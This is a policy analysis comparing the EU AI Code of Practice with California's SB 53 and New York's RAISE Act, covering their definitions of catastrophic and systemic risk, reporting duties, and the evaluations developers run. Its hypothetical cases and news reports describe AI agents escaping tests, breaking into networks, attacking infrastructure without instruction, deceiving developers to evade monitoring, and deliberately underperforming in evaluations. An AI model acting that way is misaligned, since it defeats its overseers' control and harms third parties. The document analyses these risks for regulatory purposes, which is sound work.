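Another weakness of the environmental test is that its criteria don't measure how much AI adds to climate change. Most of the table's entries for environmental harm describe how bad climate change is, and they would be just as true of steel or cement production. Bengio and colleagues cite a projection that AI computing would use about as much electricity in 2026 as Austria or Finland, which is well under 1 percent of the world's total.

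Hacker and colleagues also argue that environmental harm meets the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy. But a model's total consumption also depends on how many people use it. For example, a small model that needs 0.3 watt-hours per answer and gives 1 billion answers a day would use 300 megawatt-hours a day, ten times as much as a large model that needs 3 watt-hours per answer and gives 10 million answers a day.

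An assessor could make the criterion of collective harm stricter by asking whether any harm would remain if every victim were fully compensated. A bank could compensate most people for a wrongly refused loan. But if a whole district lost its shops because nobody there could borrow, paying the rejected applicants years later would not bring the shops back. In the fraud case, the assessor would need evidence of lasting damage, such as fewer people answering their bank's calls.

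The breadth of the criteria matters less if the law decides separately which companies have duties, as Hacker and colleagues propose. But those companies would still need to know which risks to examine, and criteria that nearly every large harm can meet don't help them choose.

### Sudden catastrophe and slow accumulation

All three harms that Hacker and colleagues tested mostly build up gradually. Uuk and colleagues think this is typical of systemic risks, which they compare to climate change rather than to sudden events. The comparison fits many of their categories, such as democracy and the economy, but not all, since the release of an engineered virus would be a sudden event.

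Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who contributed to the Uuk taxonomy, the 2026 safety report and the Hacker framework, distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Existential risks threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. A decisive risk would do so through one overwhelming event, and an accumulative risk through smaller harms that add up and interact. Uuk and colleagues cite her "perfect storm" scenario, in which several risks converge and destabilise society.

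*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the same distinction within its class of systemic risks. Its accumulative risks include mass unemployment, the concentration of power and the erosion of shared knowledge. They also include "value lock-in", in which a society's present values become permanent, and "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI and lose the ability to manage without it. Like the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues, it lists competition between developers separately from the risks.

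Slow harms need a different kind of assessment. Suppose people's ability to do an essential job without AI falls by 3 percent a year. After 20 years, they have lost about 46 percent of it (1 − 0.97²⁰). A yearly skills test with a 5 percent margin of error could not detect one year's decline, but it would clearly show the decline of about 26 percent over ten years. No test of the model before release would reveal the decline, because it happens in the users.

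By contrast, a sudden disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has about an 18 percent chance of happening at least once in 20 years (1 − 0.99²⁰). Yearly measurements would be useless, because nothing changes until the disaster happens. The developer has to look beforehand for the capability that could cause it.

Some early evidence suggests that using AI may weaken people's skills. Bengio and colleagues describe a clinical study in which doctors became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. The study can't show whether the decline would continue for years or whether practice would reverse it.

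The strongest reason to prioritize sudden catastrophes is that they leave no time to learn from mistakes. A hospital that notices its doctors' skills declining, by contrast, can make them read some scans without AI help. Accumulative risk is also a very broad category, since almost any unwelcome trend could be the start of a catastrophe. Economists still disagree about whether AI will greatly reduce employment, so a developer that had to assess the risk of mass unemployment would have little evidence to rely on.

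But slow harms can make sudden ones worse. If the tumour-detection software suddenly fails, the damage depends partly on how well the doctors can still read scans. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make a similar point about avalanches: asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the avalanche. A taxonomy that covered only sudden events would include the software failure but not the years of lost practice that made it dangerous.

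Slow harms are also easy for each provider to dismiss. If ten providers contribute equally to the 3 percent yearly decline in skills, each can honestly report that its model accounts for only 0.3 percent. To see the full decline, someone would have to measure the skills of all ten models' users together, and a single provider has neither the data nor much reason to do so.

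## Harm thresholds in California and New York law

The American state laws on frontier AI, in California and New York, use the term "catastrophic risk" instead of "systemic risk". They define it by an amount of harm and a short list of things a model might do to cause it, and they do not cover harm that builds up slowly. California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has applied since 1 January 2026, according to CalMatters (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

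### More than 50 people or $1 billion

The full text of the Californian law is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

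- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm.

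Another exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model). This gives developers a baseline, which the EU's definition lacks. In California, a developer claiming this exclusion for its model's advice on nerve agents has to compare that advice with sources such as textbooks and websites, not with the output of last year's models.

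The choice of dangers follows advice from experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. They recommended concentrating on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society is used to from older technologies such as search engines. *SB 53* (September 2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, argues that each danger on the list would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed.

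New York's definition differs from California's only in trivial wording (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The New York legislature passed its own version of the RAISE Act in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul responded by proposing a near copy of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators then negotiated some stronger provisions back in. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* dates the signing of the amended text to 27 March 2026. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, whose definition Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to the other two.

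### Which developers the laws cover

Both laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

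Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. A start-up with $300 million in revenue and an equally powerful model must publish some basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. But the fines, up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York, apply only to large developers, so a start-up that broke the law by failing to report an incident would not face them.

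New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

The compute threshold also limits which harms count. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations helped someone kill 1,000 people, the main part of SB 53 would not treat this as a catastrophic risk, because the model used too little compute to count as a frontier model. The law's wider whistleblower rules protect staff who work on serious safety risks at a frontier developer, and they cover dangers from its smaller foundation models.

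### Risks to assess and incidents to report

The definition of catastrophic risk determines what a large developer has to assess in advance. A separate definition, of a "critical safety incident", determines what developers have to report afterwards. Both states list the same four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
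- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and not during a test designed to provoke such deception

The limits of 50 people and $1 billion matter directly only for the second kind. One injury is enough for the first and third, and the fourth requires no injury or damage. Oddly, a developer must report a model that escapes its control and breaks one technician's arm, but may not have to report a model that attacks a bank on its own and destroys $900 million worth of data.

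California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they know, or have good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. In both states, developers must alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

California legislators changed both definitions late in the process. The earlier wording appears in an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 2025 hearing.

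| | Bill in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Where the harm comes from | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model carries out an attack or assists in one | The model attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Theft of parameters | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
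| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |

The lower casualty threshold broadened the law, but the other changes in the table narrowed it. These changes greatly affect the hypothetical cases below.

### An attack on ports

Suppose an AI agent running on a frontier model attacks the control systems of several ports without anyone's instruction, destroying $1.3 billion worth of equipment and data but injuring no one. The attack is a single incident, the agent acted without human oversight, and the damage is above the threshold. A foreseeable and material risk of such an attack is therefore a catastrophic risk, and the attack itself is reportable.

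The port companies' shares might also lose $4 billion in value, but that loss would not count toward the limit. If the physical damage were only $700 million, the attack would stay below the limit even with the $4 billion loss.

Who directs the attack matters much more. Suppose a criminal gang uses the same model to find weaknesses and write the code, but chooses each target and approves each step itself. On a plain reading, the model then acts under human oversight, even though the humans are criminals. It also hasn't helped with a listed weapon or escaped anyone's control, so the same $1.3 billion in damage falls outside the definition. The July 2025 bill would have covered this case because its definition included assistance with cyberattacks. The EU's Code of Practice also covers attackers who use a model as a tool.

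### 400,000 small frauds

Suppose agents running on one frontier model telephone pensioners, pretend to be their grandchildren and persuade 400,000 of them to send $5,000 each. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the limit. If nobody supervises the calls, the conduct qualifies as theft by false pretence. Whether the harm meets the threshold then depends on whether the calls count as a single incident, a term neither state defines.

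If 50 unconnected gangs each stole $40 million over a year, the thefts would almost certainly not count as one incident. If one gang launched all the calls on the same weekend with one command, a prosecutor could argue that it was one incident with 400,000 victims. The bill's history weakens that argument. The July wording included a "scheme, or course of conduct", which describes a fraud campaign well, and a court could infer from its removal that legislators wanted to exclude such campaigns.

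The single-incident condition means that developers don't have to add up every small theft involving their models. Without it, the total for a popular model could pass $1 billion over several years even if no single theft was catastrophic. But the condition also means that the developer in this example may have no duty under SB 53 to look for a pattern that only it can see.

### A break-in that costs little

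In the last case, a model escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital group's network, where it copies the medical records of 2 million patients. Nobody is hurt, and the hospitals spend $3 million on investigators and new servers.

The $3 million in damage is 0.3 percent of the threshold. The developer would have to report the break-in only if the model had deceived it in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the July 2025 bill, the damage might have been enough to require a report, because a loss of control that caused financial damage was reportable. The loss of privacy would not have mattered under either version.

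The break-in could still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, since a model that can enter a hospital network might also be able to shut one down. A large developer should therefore consider it in its next assessment. SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state, normally every three months, but the summaries are confidential.

In a similar case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't cover the intrusion, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, sees this as a mistake. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

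OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal sets no minimum amount of damage, so it would cover the hospital case, but it might not require developers to report what they find.

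### The case for numerical thresholds

A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument than the AI Act's word "significant", because a developer can't claim that 200 deaths are too few to matter. The list of causes is even more useful, since it gives engineers specific abilities to test for, such as expert-level help with weapons.

Thresholds also limit the law's burden on companies. The Assembly committee describes SB 53 as "very light-touch", since it prescribes no particular tests and asks companies to explain how they manage a few extreme dangers. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would formalise what Anthropic and several competitors already did. The immediate benefit therefore seems small, but Anthropic argued that companies might otherwise cut back their safety work to compete. Anthropic has an interest in the bill, since a law that matches its own practice would require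 little change from it while binding its rivals. Its argument is still reasonable, because companies can most easily drop voluntary commitments when competition is fiercest.

The high limits also direct developers' attention to sudden catastrophes, which, unlike slow harms, leave no time to learn from mistakes.

### The case against

The most obvious objection is that the definition ignores harm to rights. A model could lower the scores of 10 million job applicants with foreign-sounding names without creating a catastrophic risk, because discrimination isn't on the list of causes and rarely damages property. Supporters can reply that other laws cover discrimination and that SB 53 leaves those laws in force. The EU Code's drafters made the same argument, and critics found several gaps in it.

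The definition also excludes some very deadly accidents. Suppose a faulty update to a model causes pharmacies to give out wrong doses, and 60 patients die. The death toll exceeds the threshold, but the model hasn't helped with a weapon, attacked anyone or evaded control. It also hasn't committed anything like murder, which generally requires intent or something close to it. According to the committee's own analysis, a flaw in one widely used model could disrupt healthcare and finance, but the definition covers such a failure only if it involves listed conduct.

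The thresholds are also harder to apply before an event than after it, because SB 53 doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "foreseeable and material". Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $5 billion attack in the next year, and another has a 1 in 5 chance of causing a $900 million attack. The expected damage is $5 million for the first and $180 million for the second, but only the first can be a catastrophic risk under the law.

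In practice, a developer can't estimate damage so precisely. A model that could destroy $900 million worth of data could probably destroy $1.1 billion worth, so its developer would be unwise to rely on the difference. The exact limit is therefore less arbitrary in its effects, but it also provides less certainty than it seems to. Much depends on vaguer words such as "material" and "meaningful". Business groups similarly complained that the terms in the whistleblower rules, which protect reports of a "specific and substantial danger", are inherently subjective.

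Even after an attack, it can take months to work out the value of lost data. The business groups objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, and New York's 72-hour deadline will be harder to meet. Developers in both states can amend a report later, but they first have to decide whether the incident is reportable.

### How the definitions could change

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review doesn't have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk. In New York, a new office in the state's financial regulator will publish an annual report from 2028 that can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act. The office can also consider additional reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature,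 which might let it ask about incidents that cause little measurable damage.

Congress could replace the Californian definition with a different one or with none, because SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar, the Daily Herald reports. California can also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own reporting rules if the standard is at least substantially equivalent. That would change where developers send their reports, but they would still have to assess catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

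## How the taxonomy shapes developers' risk assessments

The EU's Code of Practice, unlike SB 53, sets out the steps a signatory must take for every systemic risk it identifies. The steps are nearly the same for each risk, but a signatory can avoid them much more easily for some risks than for others.

### Cyber offence from scenario to release

Every signatory has to treat cyber offence as a systemic risk. Under Measure 2.2, it then writes scenarios of how the harm might happen, and decides how many are appropriate and how detailed they should be. For the earlier example of an attack on a power grid, one scenario might describe five criminals with some technical training who use the model to enter the grid's control system. Another might describe an AI agent that starts the attack without instructions. The provider needs human volunteers to test the first scenario. To test the second, it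 has to let an agent act on its own in a copy of the network and observe what it does. A provider that wrote only the first scenario might never think to run the second test.

Commitment 3 of the Code covers the analysis of each risk. The provider gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as records of past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts. It also evaluates the model with methods that are at least state-of-the-art, including some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Testers must draw out the model's full abilities with at least the skill of real attackers, and guard against deliberate underperformance by the model. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as, or safer than, a model that qualifies as a safe reference, or the provider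 has searched early and found no qualified evaluators.

Risk modelling connects the test results to real-world harm. In the invented experiment with 40 teams, 9 of the 20 teams that used the new model broke into a copy of the grid's network. Real grids have staff who watch for intruders, so the provider can't assume that real attackers would succeed 45 percent of the time. It has to estimate how many groups would try, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do.

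The Code accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate", or in numbers. Suppose the provider estimates that 40 groups a year will try to attack a European grid, and that a successful attack costs €400 million. An attempt succeeds 1 time in 1,000 without the model and 5 times in 1,000 with it. The provider also believes its safeguards would stop 30 of the 40 groups from getting useful help.

| Situation | Chance of at least one successful attack in a year | Expected damage in a year |
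|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the model | 4% | €16 million |
| All 40 groups use the model without safeguards | 18% | €80 million |
| Safeguards stop 30 groups | 8% | €32 million |

The safeguards prevent three-quarters of the damage the model would add. But the result depends heavily on the number of groups and the share that the safeguards would stop, and the experiment measured neither. If the safeguards stopped only 10 groups, the expected damage would be €64 million.

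Under Measure 4.1, the provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using risk tiers it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Suppose one tier begins when half of such teams can break in. The measured rate of 45 percent is below this limit, but with only 20 teams, the true rate could easily be between about 25 and 65 percent. The Code requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty, so a careful provider would act as if the model had reached the tier. A less careful provider could have set the limit at 70 percent, but it would have had to justify that choice in its framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risks.

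If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider has to reduce it before going ahead. It could train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or give access only to users it has checked. It also has to protect the model against theft, unless anyone can already download a more capable model. The provider then repeats the assessment, starting with identifying the risks.

The provider describes its risk assessment in a model report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. The report has to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can check whether a low score means that the model lacks the capability or that the test was badly designed.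 Providers generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

The tests can themselves be dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their ability to attack computer systems, much like the evaluations the Code requires for cyber offence. The Code's security rules call for running models in isolated environments, but an evaluation that draws out a model's full abilities is also a demanding test of that isolation.

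### Where the duties become looser

Discrimination is not one of the four specified risks, so a provider has to consider it but can conclude that it isn't systemic. The Code's duties depend mostly on whether the provider decides a risk is systemic.

| Step | Specified risk, such as cyber offence | Other risk that the provider accepts as systemic | Other risk that the provider rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
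| Scenarios | Required | Required | Not required |
| Internal and external evaluations | Required, with the exceptions above | Required, with the same exceptions | Not required |
| Estimate of probability and severity | Required | Required | Not required |
| Criteria for an acceptable risk | Risk tiers | Risk tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable | Not required |
| Forecast of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | Required | Required only if the provider uses tiers | Not required |
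| Model report | Full results | Full results | Description of how the provider identified its systemic risks |
| Report of a serious incident | Required | Required | Required |

The first two columns differ only in the tiers and the forecasts that depend on them. The more flexible rule makes sense for discrimination, because tiers have to refer to capabilities and a more capable model isn't necessarily more biased. A provider could instead require that changing only the name on a loan application not change the approval rate by more than half a percentage point.

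The duties can also become looser in practice even when the text is the same. The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, but for a risk that few people study, the state of the art may be a short questionnaire. A qualified outside evaluator may also be hard to find, in which case the provider can go ahead without one as long as it takes the extra uncertainty into account.

A provider must report serious incidents whether or not it considered the risk systemic. The initial report is normally due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious damage to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved.

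The provider also has to take incidents into account the next time it lists possible risks, so it may have to reconsider a risk it rejected earlier. This works better for accidents than for discrimination. People notice when a power grid fails, but in the earlier example of 500 firms that each approved about 20 too few applications, no single firm was likely to see the fault. If nobody looks for the pattern across firms, the incident may never be reported.

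### Who signed, and what their own frameworks track

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI, which the article calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk, but it has to show compliance in its own way.

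Most of these companies also publish their own frameworks, which they began writing before the Code existed. The table compares 2025 versions of five of these frameworks. Companies revise them often and may track other risks in later versions.

| Risk | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (May 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Microsoft (February 2025) | Meta (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
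| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological, with the others under study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Chemical and biological only |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Under study | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Partly, as AI self-improvement | Partly, as automated AI research | Partly, as automated AI research and early work on misalignment | Partly, as advanced autonomy | No |
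| Harmful manipulation | No, dropped in this version | No | Yes, added in this version | No | No |
| Discrimination | No | No | No | No | No |

All five frameworks cover at least some weapons, and all but Anthropic's set levels of concern for cyberattacks. Only Google DeepMind's has a threshold for manipulation.

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework in December 2023 but removed it in April 2025. It said the framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. One criterion requires harm to be sudden or impossible to remedy, and changes in public opinion are rarely either. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that its usage rules and misuse investigations already dealt with political manipulation.

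Anthropic had a different reason, which was that researchers did not yet understand persuasion well enough for a firm commitment, though it acknowledged that very persuasive models could be dangerous. Hugging Face had objected to the Code's manipulation entry on similar grounds. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Its threshold concerns models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

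Better research could answer Anthropic's objection, because developers can set a threshold for an ability that researchers can measure reliably. It would not necessarily answer OpenAI's objection, which is about how large and how sudden the harm is. Under the Code, harm can be systemic without being sudden, because speed is only a contributing characteristic.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed the Code, so they have to define risk tiers for manipulation even though their own frameworks left it out. This is the clearest case of the mandatory list requiring more than companies had chosen to do. The list may also have influenced Google DeepMind, which added manipulation to its framework two months after the final Code appeared.

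None of the five frameworks covers discrimination. But a signatory could keep its old framework for the public and write a broader one for the EU, so the table doesn't show whether companies comply with the Code.

### Whether tests exist for the named risks

A duty to run state-of-the-art evaluations achieves little if nobody has developed good ones. Vanschoren (2025) reviewed the available tests in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's research centre. He found that tests of cyberattack abilities were quite mature, that several projects were working on tests related to chemical and biological weapons, and that tests of manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage.

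Vanschoren's examples show how poorly some tests matched the risks in the Code. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one AI tries to persuade another to send it money. The Code's definition of manipulation concerns large populations or important decision-makers, and tactics that work on an AI may not work on them. For loss of control, he cites the research organisation METR's measure of the longest tasks that AI agents can complete half of the time. This measures how much a model can do without help, but not whether it would obey an order to stop.

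The 2025 review used the Code's March draft. Researchers have developed more tests since, so the shortage is probably less severe now. Vanschoren also noticed that the Code pays more attention than most AI safety research to security and misuse, and less to content such as biased answers. Developers may therefore have better tests for some risks they can reject than for some they must assess.

Matteo Prandi and his co-authors tried to measure this imbalance in *Bench-2-CoP*. They chose five benchmarks from those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported using, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether questions written by experts would cover more of the Code. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, of which 115,700 come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

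The researchers first labelled 597 of the questions by hand, noting which of the Code's capabilities and propensities each one tested. They gave the same task to three AI models and chose the one that agreed with them most, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, Gemini scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. It then labelled all 194,955 questions, and could give a question several labels.

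| What the question tests | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to invent facts | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Ability to operate autonomously | 5 |
| Ability to evade oversight, copy itself or automate AI research | 0 |

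Some of these numbers overstate how much the benchmarks test. Most of the questions about invented facts come from MMLU, where the researchers counted a wrong answer to a factual question as an invention, though a model can get a fact wrong without making it up. 96 percent of the bias questions come from a single benchmark, BBQ, which covers nine characteristics such as race and gender from a mostly Western point of view.

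The researchers also added up the labels relevant to each of the four specified risks, so a question with two relevant labels counts twice. By this count, 88.2 percent of the questions relate to manipulation, 1.7 percent to weapons, 0.8 percent to cyber offence and 0.4 percent to loss of control. The manipulation figure is misleading because nearly all of these questions concern invented facts and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 percent, test the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

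The low numbers for weapons and cyberattacks are uncertain too. The hand-labelled sample was so small that it would include, on average, only about 0.1 of the 31 cyber questions, so it probably contained none. The kappa scores are therefore weak evidence of how well Gemini recognises such questions. The choice of benchmarks matters even more. The researchers did not include SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported using. They also acknowledge that companies commission confidential tests from organisations such as METR.

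The study is good evidence that the best-known public benchmarks can't show whether a model poses the four specified risks, but much weaker evidence that developers don't test for those risks at all. As Prandi and his co-authors recommend, regulators should also look at other evidence, including attempts by experts to make the model misbehave.

### What experts thought would reduce the risks

Developers also have to decide which safeguards to use, and here too the answer depends on how they categorise the risks. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked experts to rate 27 measures. They invited 303 people and received 76 complete responses. For each measure, the experts stated how far they agreed that it would reduce four kinds of risk:

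- disruption of critical sectors, including through cyberattacks
- negative effects on democratic processes
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and other serious risks to public health and safety
- harmful bias and discrimination

Uuk and colleagues recommend eight of the measures, and five of these had more than 60 percent agreement for all four risks. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 percent of the experts thought that reporting incidents and sharing security information would help. The range was 70 to 86 percent for risk assessments before release, 66 to 75 percent for protecting whistleblowers, 63 to 83 percent for outside checks of how companies test for dangerous capabilities, and 62 to 87 percent for independent audits before release. Almost two-thirds of the experts included independent audits among the ten measures they would combine.

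At least 91 percent of the experts surveyed thought each measure was technically feasible. The measures most often considered infeasible were identity checks on users (9 percent) and techniques for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge (8 percent).

These results are probably optimistic, because Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator supervised it. Only 8 percent of respondents worked in industry. With 76 answers, a result of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so small differences between measures mean little.

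The four categories further limited the results because they didn't include loss of control, although 38 percent of the respondents specialized in AI safety. The survey therefore can't show which measures would work best against one of the Code's mandatory risks. An expert who considered limits on a model's autonomy essential for keeping control of it, but almost irrelevant to biased hiring, had no separate place to record the first opinion. The survey did cover discrimination and democracy, which the Code doesn't specify as separate risks.

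Broad categories can also hide differences within a risk. Some participants wanted more specific scenarios, such as a government that uses AI to develop a new pathogen. Identity checks might stop an amateur, but probably not an intelligence service with false papers. The Code's scenarios address this problem by having the provider describe how the harm would happen before it chooses a safeguard.

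The experts' comments suggest that some measures suit only certain kinds of risk. The experts thought emergency drills would help with sudden events but much less with bias or gradual damage to democracy. Some doubted that audits could find biases or slowly developing risks. A developer that considered only sudden disasters could therefore choose safeguards that work well against them but do little about discrimination.

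The Code includes versions of several measures the experts favoured, such as external evaluations and incident reports. But the survey's "intolerable risk thresholds" were set by a third party, such as a regulator, and 51 to 78 percent of the experts thought these would help. Under Measure 4.1, providers set the tiers themselves, so the survey offers less support for the Code's version.

### The AI Office since August 2026

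The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that it can request technical documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. The Commission's announcement named the Code's four specified risks, plus threats to fundamental rights, as large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address. The announcement doesn't change the law, but it would weaken a provider's claim that the Commission is concerned only with the four specified risks.

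The first formal requests for information followed within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

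Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq lists only subjects that come after a provider has decided which risks are systemic, though the questions about Article 55 may have covered that decision. If they did not, a provider could describe its tests for cyber offence in detail without explaining why it never tested for discrimination.

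A request for information is an early step and doesn't mean the AI Office suspects a company of breaking the law. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents.

Other parts of the new system could bring neglected risks to the office's attention. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool, and a channel for downstream providers to report suspected violations by a model's developer. If the recruitment firm in the earlier example noticed that its model treated some names unfairly, it could tell the office as well as the developer. The office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and a supporting panel of 60 independent experts.

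It is too early to tell how strictly the office will use its powers. A Commission official told Soares that it wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Several research and civil-society organisations, including SaferAI, had urged the Commission to act early. SaferAI's Chloé Touzet expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years, and wanted regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

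### Do the named risks crowd out the others?

Touzet's advice about companies raises the same problem as the Code's list of risks, because attention to a few companies or risks leaves less for the others. Suppose a small provider has one evaluation team and 80 working days before a release. It can spend 20 days on each of the four specified risks, the minimum the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. If it adds six more risks, it has only 8 days for each of the ten, unless it hires more people or delays the release.

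The Code makes this problem worse because it offers few options between a full assessment and none. It allows less scrutiny for smaller risks, but a provider with a borderline case still has a strong financial reason to conclude that the risk isn't systemic.

The best argument against a longer mandatory list is that it could produce more documents without more tests. The Digital Services Act requires X to consider broad categories of harm every year, but X's reports never mentioned Grok as a possible risk. If the Code required an assessment of every example in its appendix, from privacy to non-human welfare, a provider could write two pages about each and run no experiments. This is harder to do with four risks that have measurable tiers, because the AI Office can ask what the tier was and how the model scored.

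But X's reports are one example of careless assessment and don't prove that broad assessments always fail. The argument also assumes that no one will measure a risk unless it is on the mandatory list. Yet Prandi and his co-authors found far more public test questions about bias than about cyberattacks, and the benchmarks they studied predate the final Code. Developers could easily measure bias with existing tests, but the Code requires them to decide how much bias is too much only if they accept that bias is a systemic risk.

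The benchmark counts can't show whether this has changed since. The AI Office could compare model reports over several years to see whether companies test less for bias, privacy problems or unreliable answers as they work more on the four specified systemic risks. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they see only summaries.

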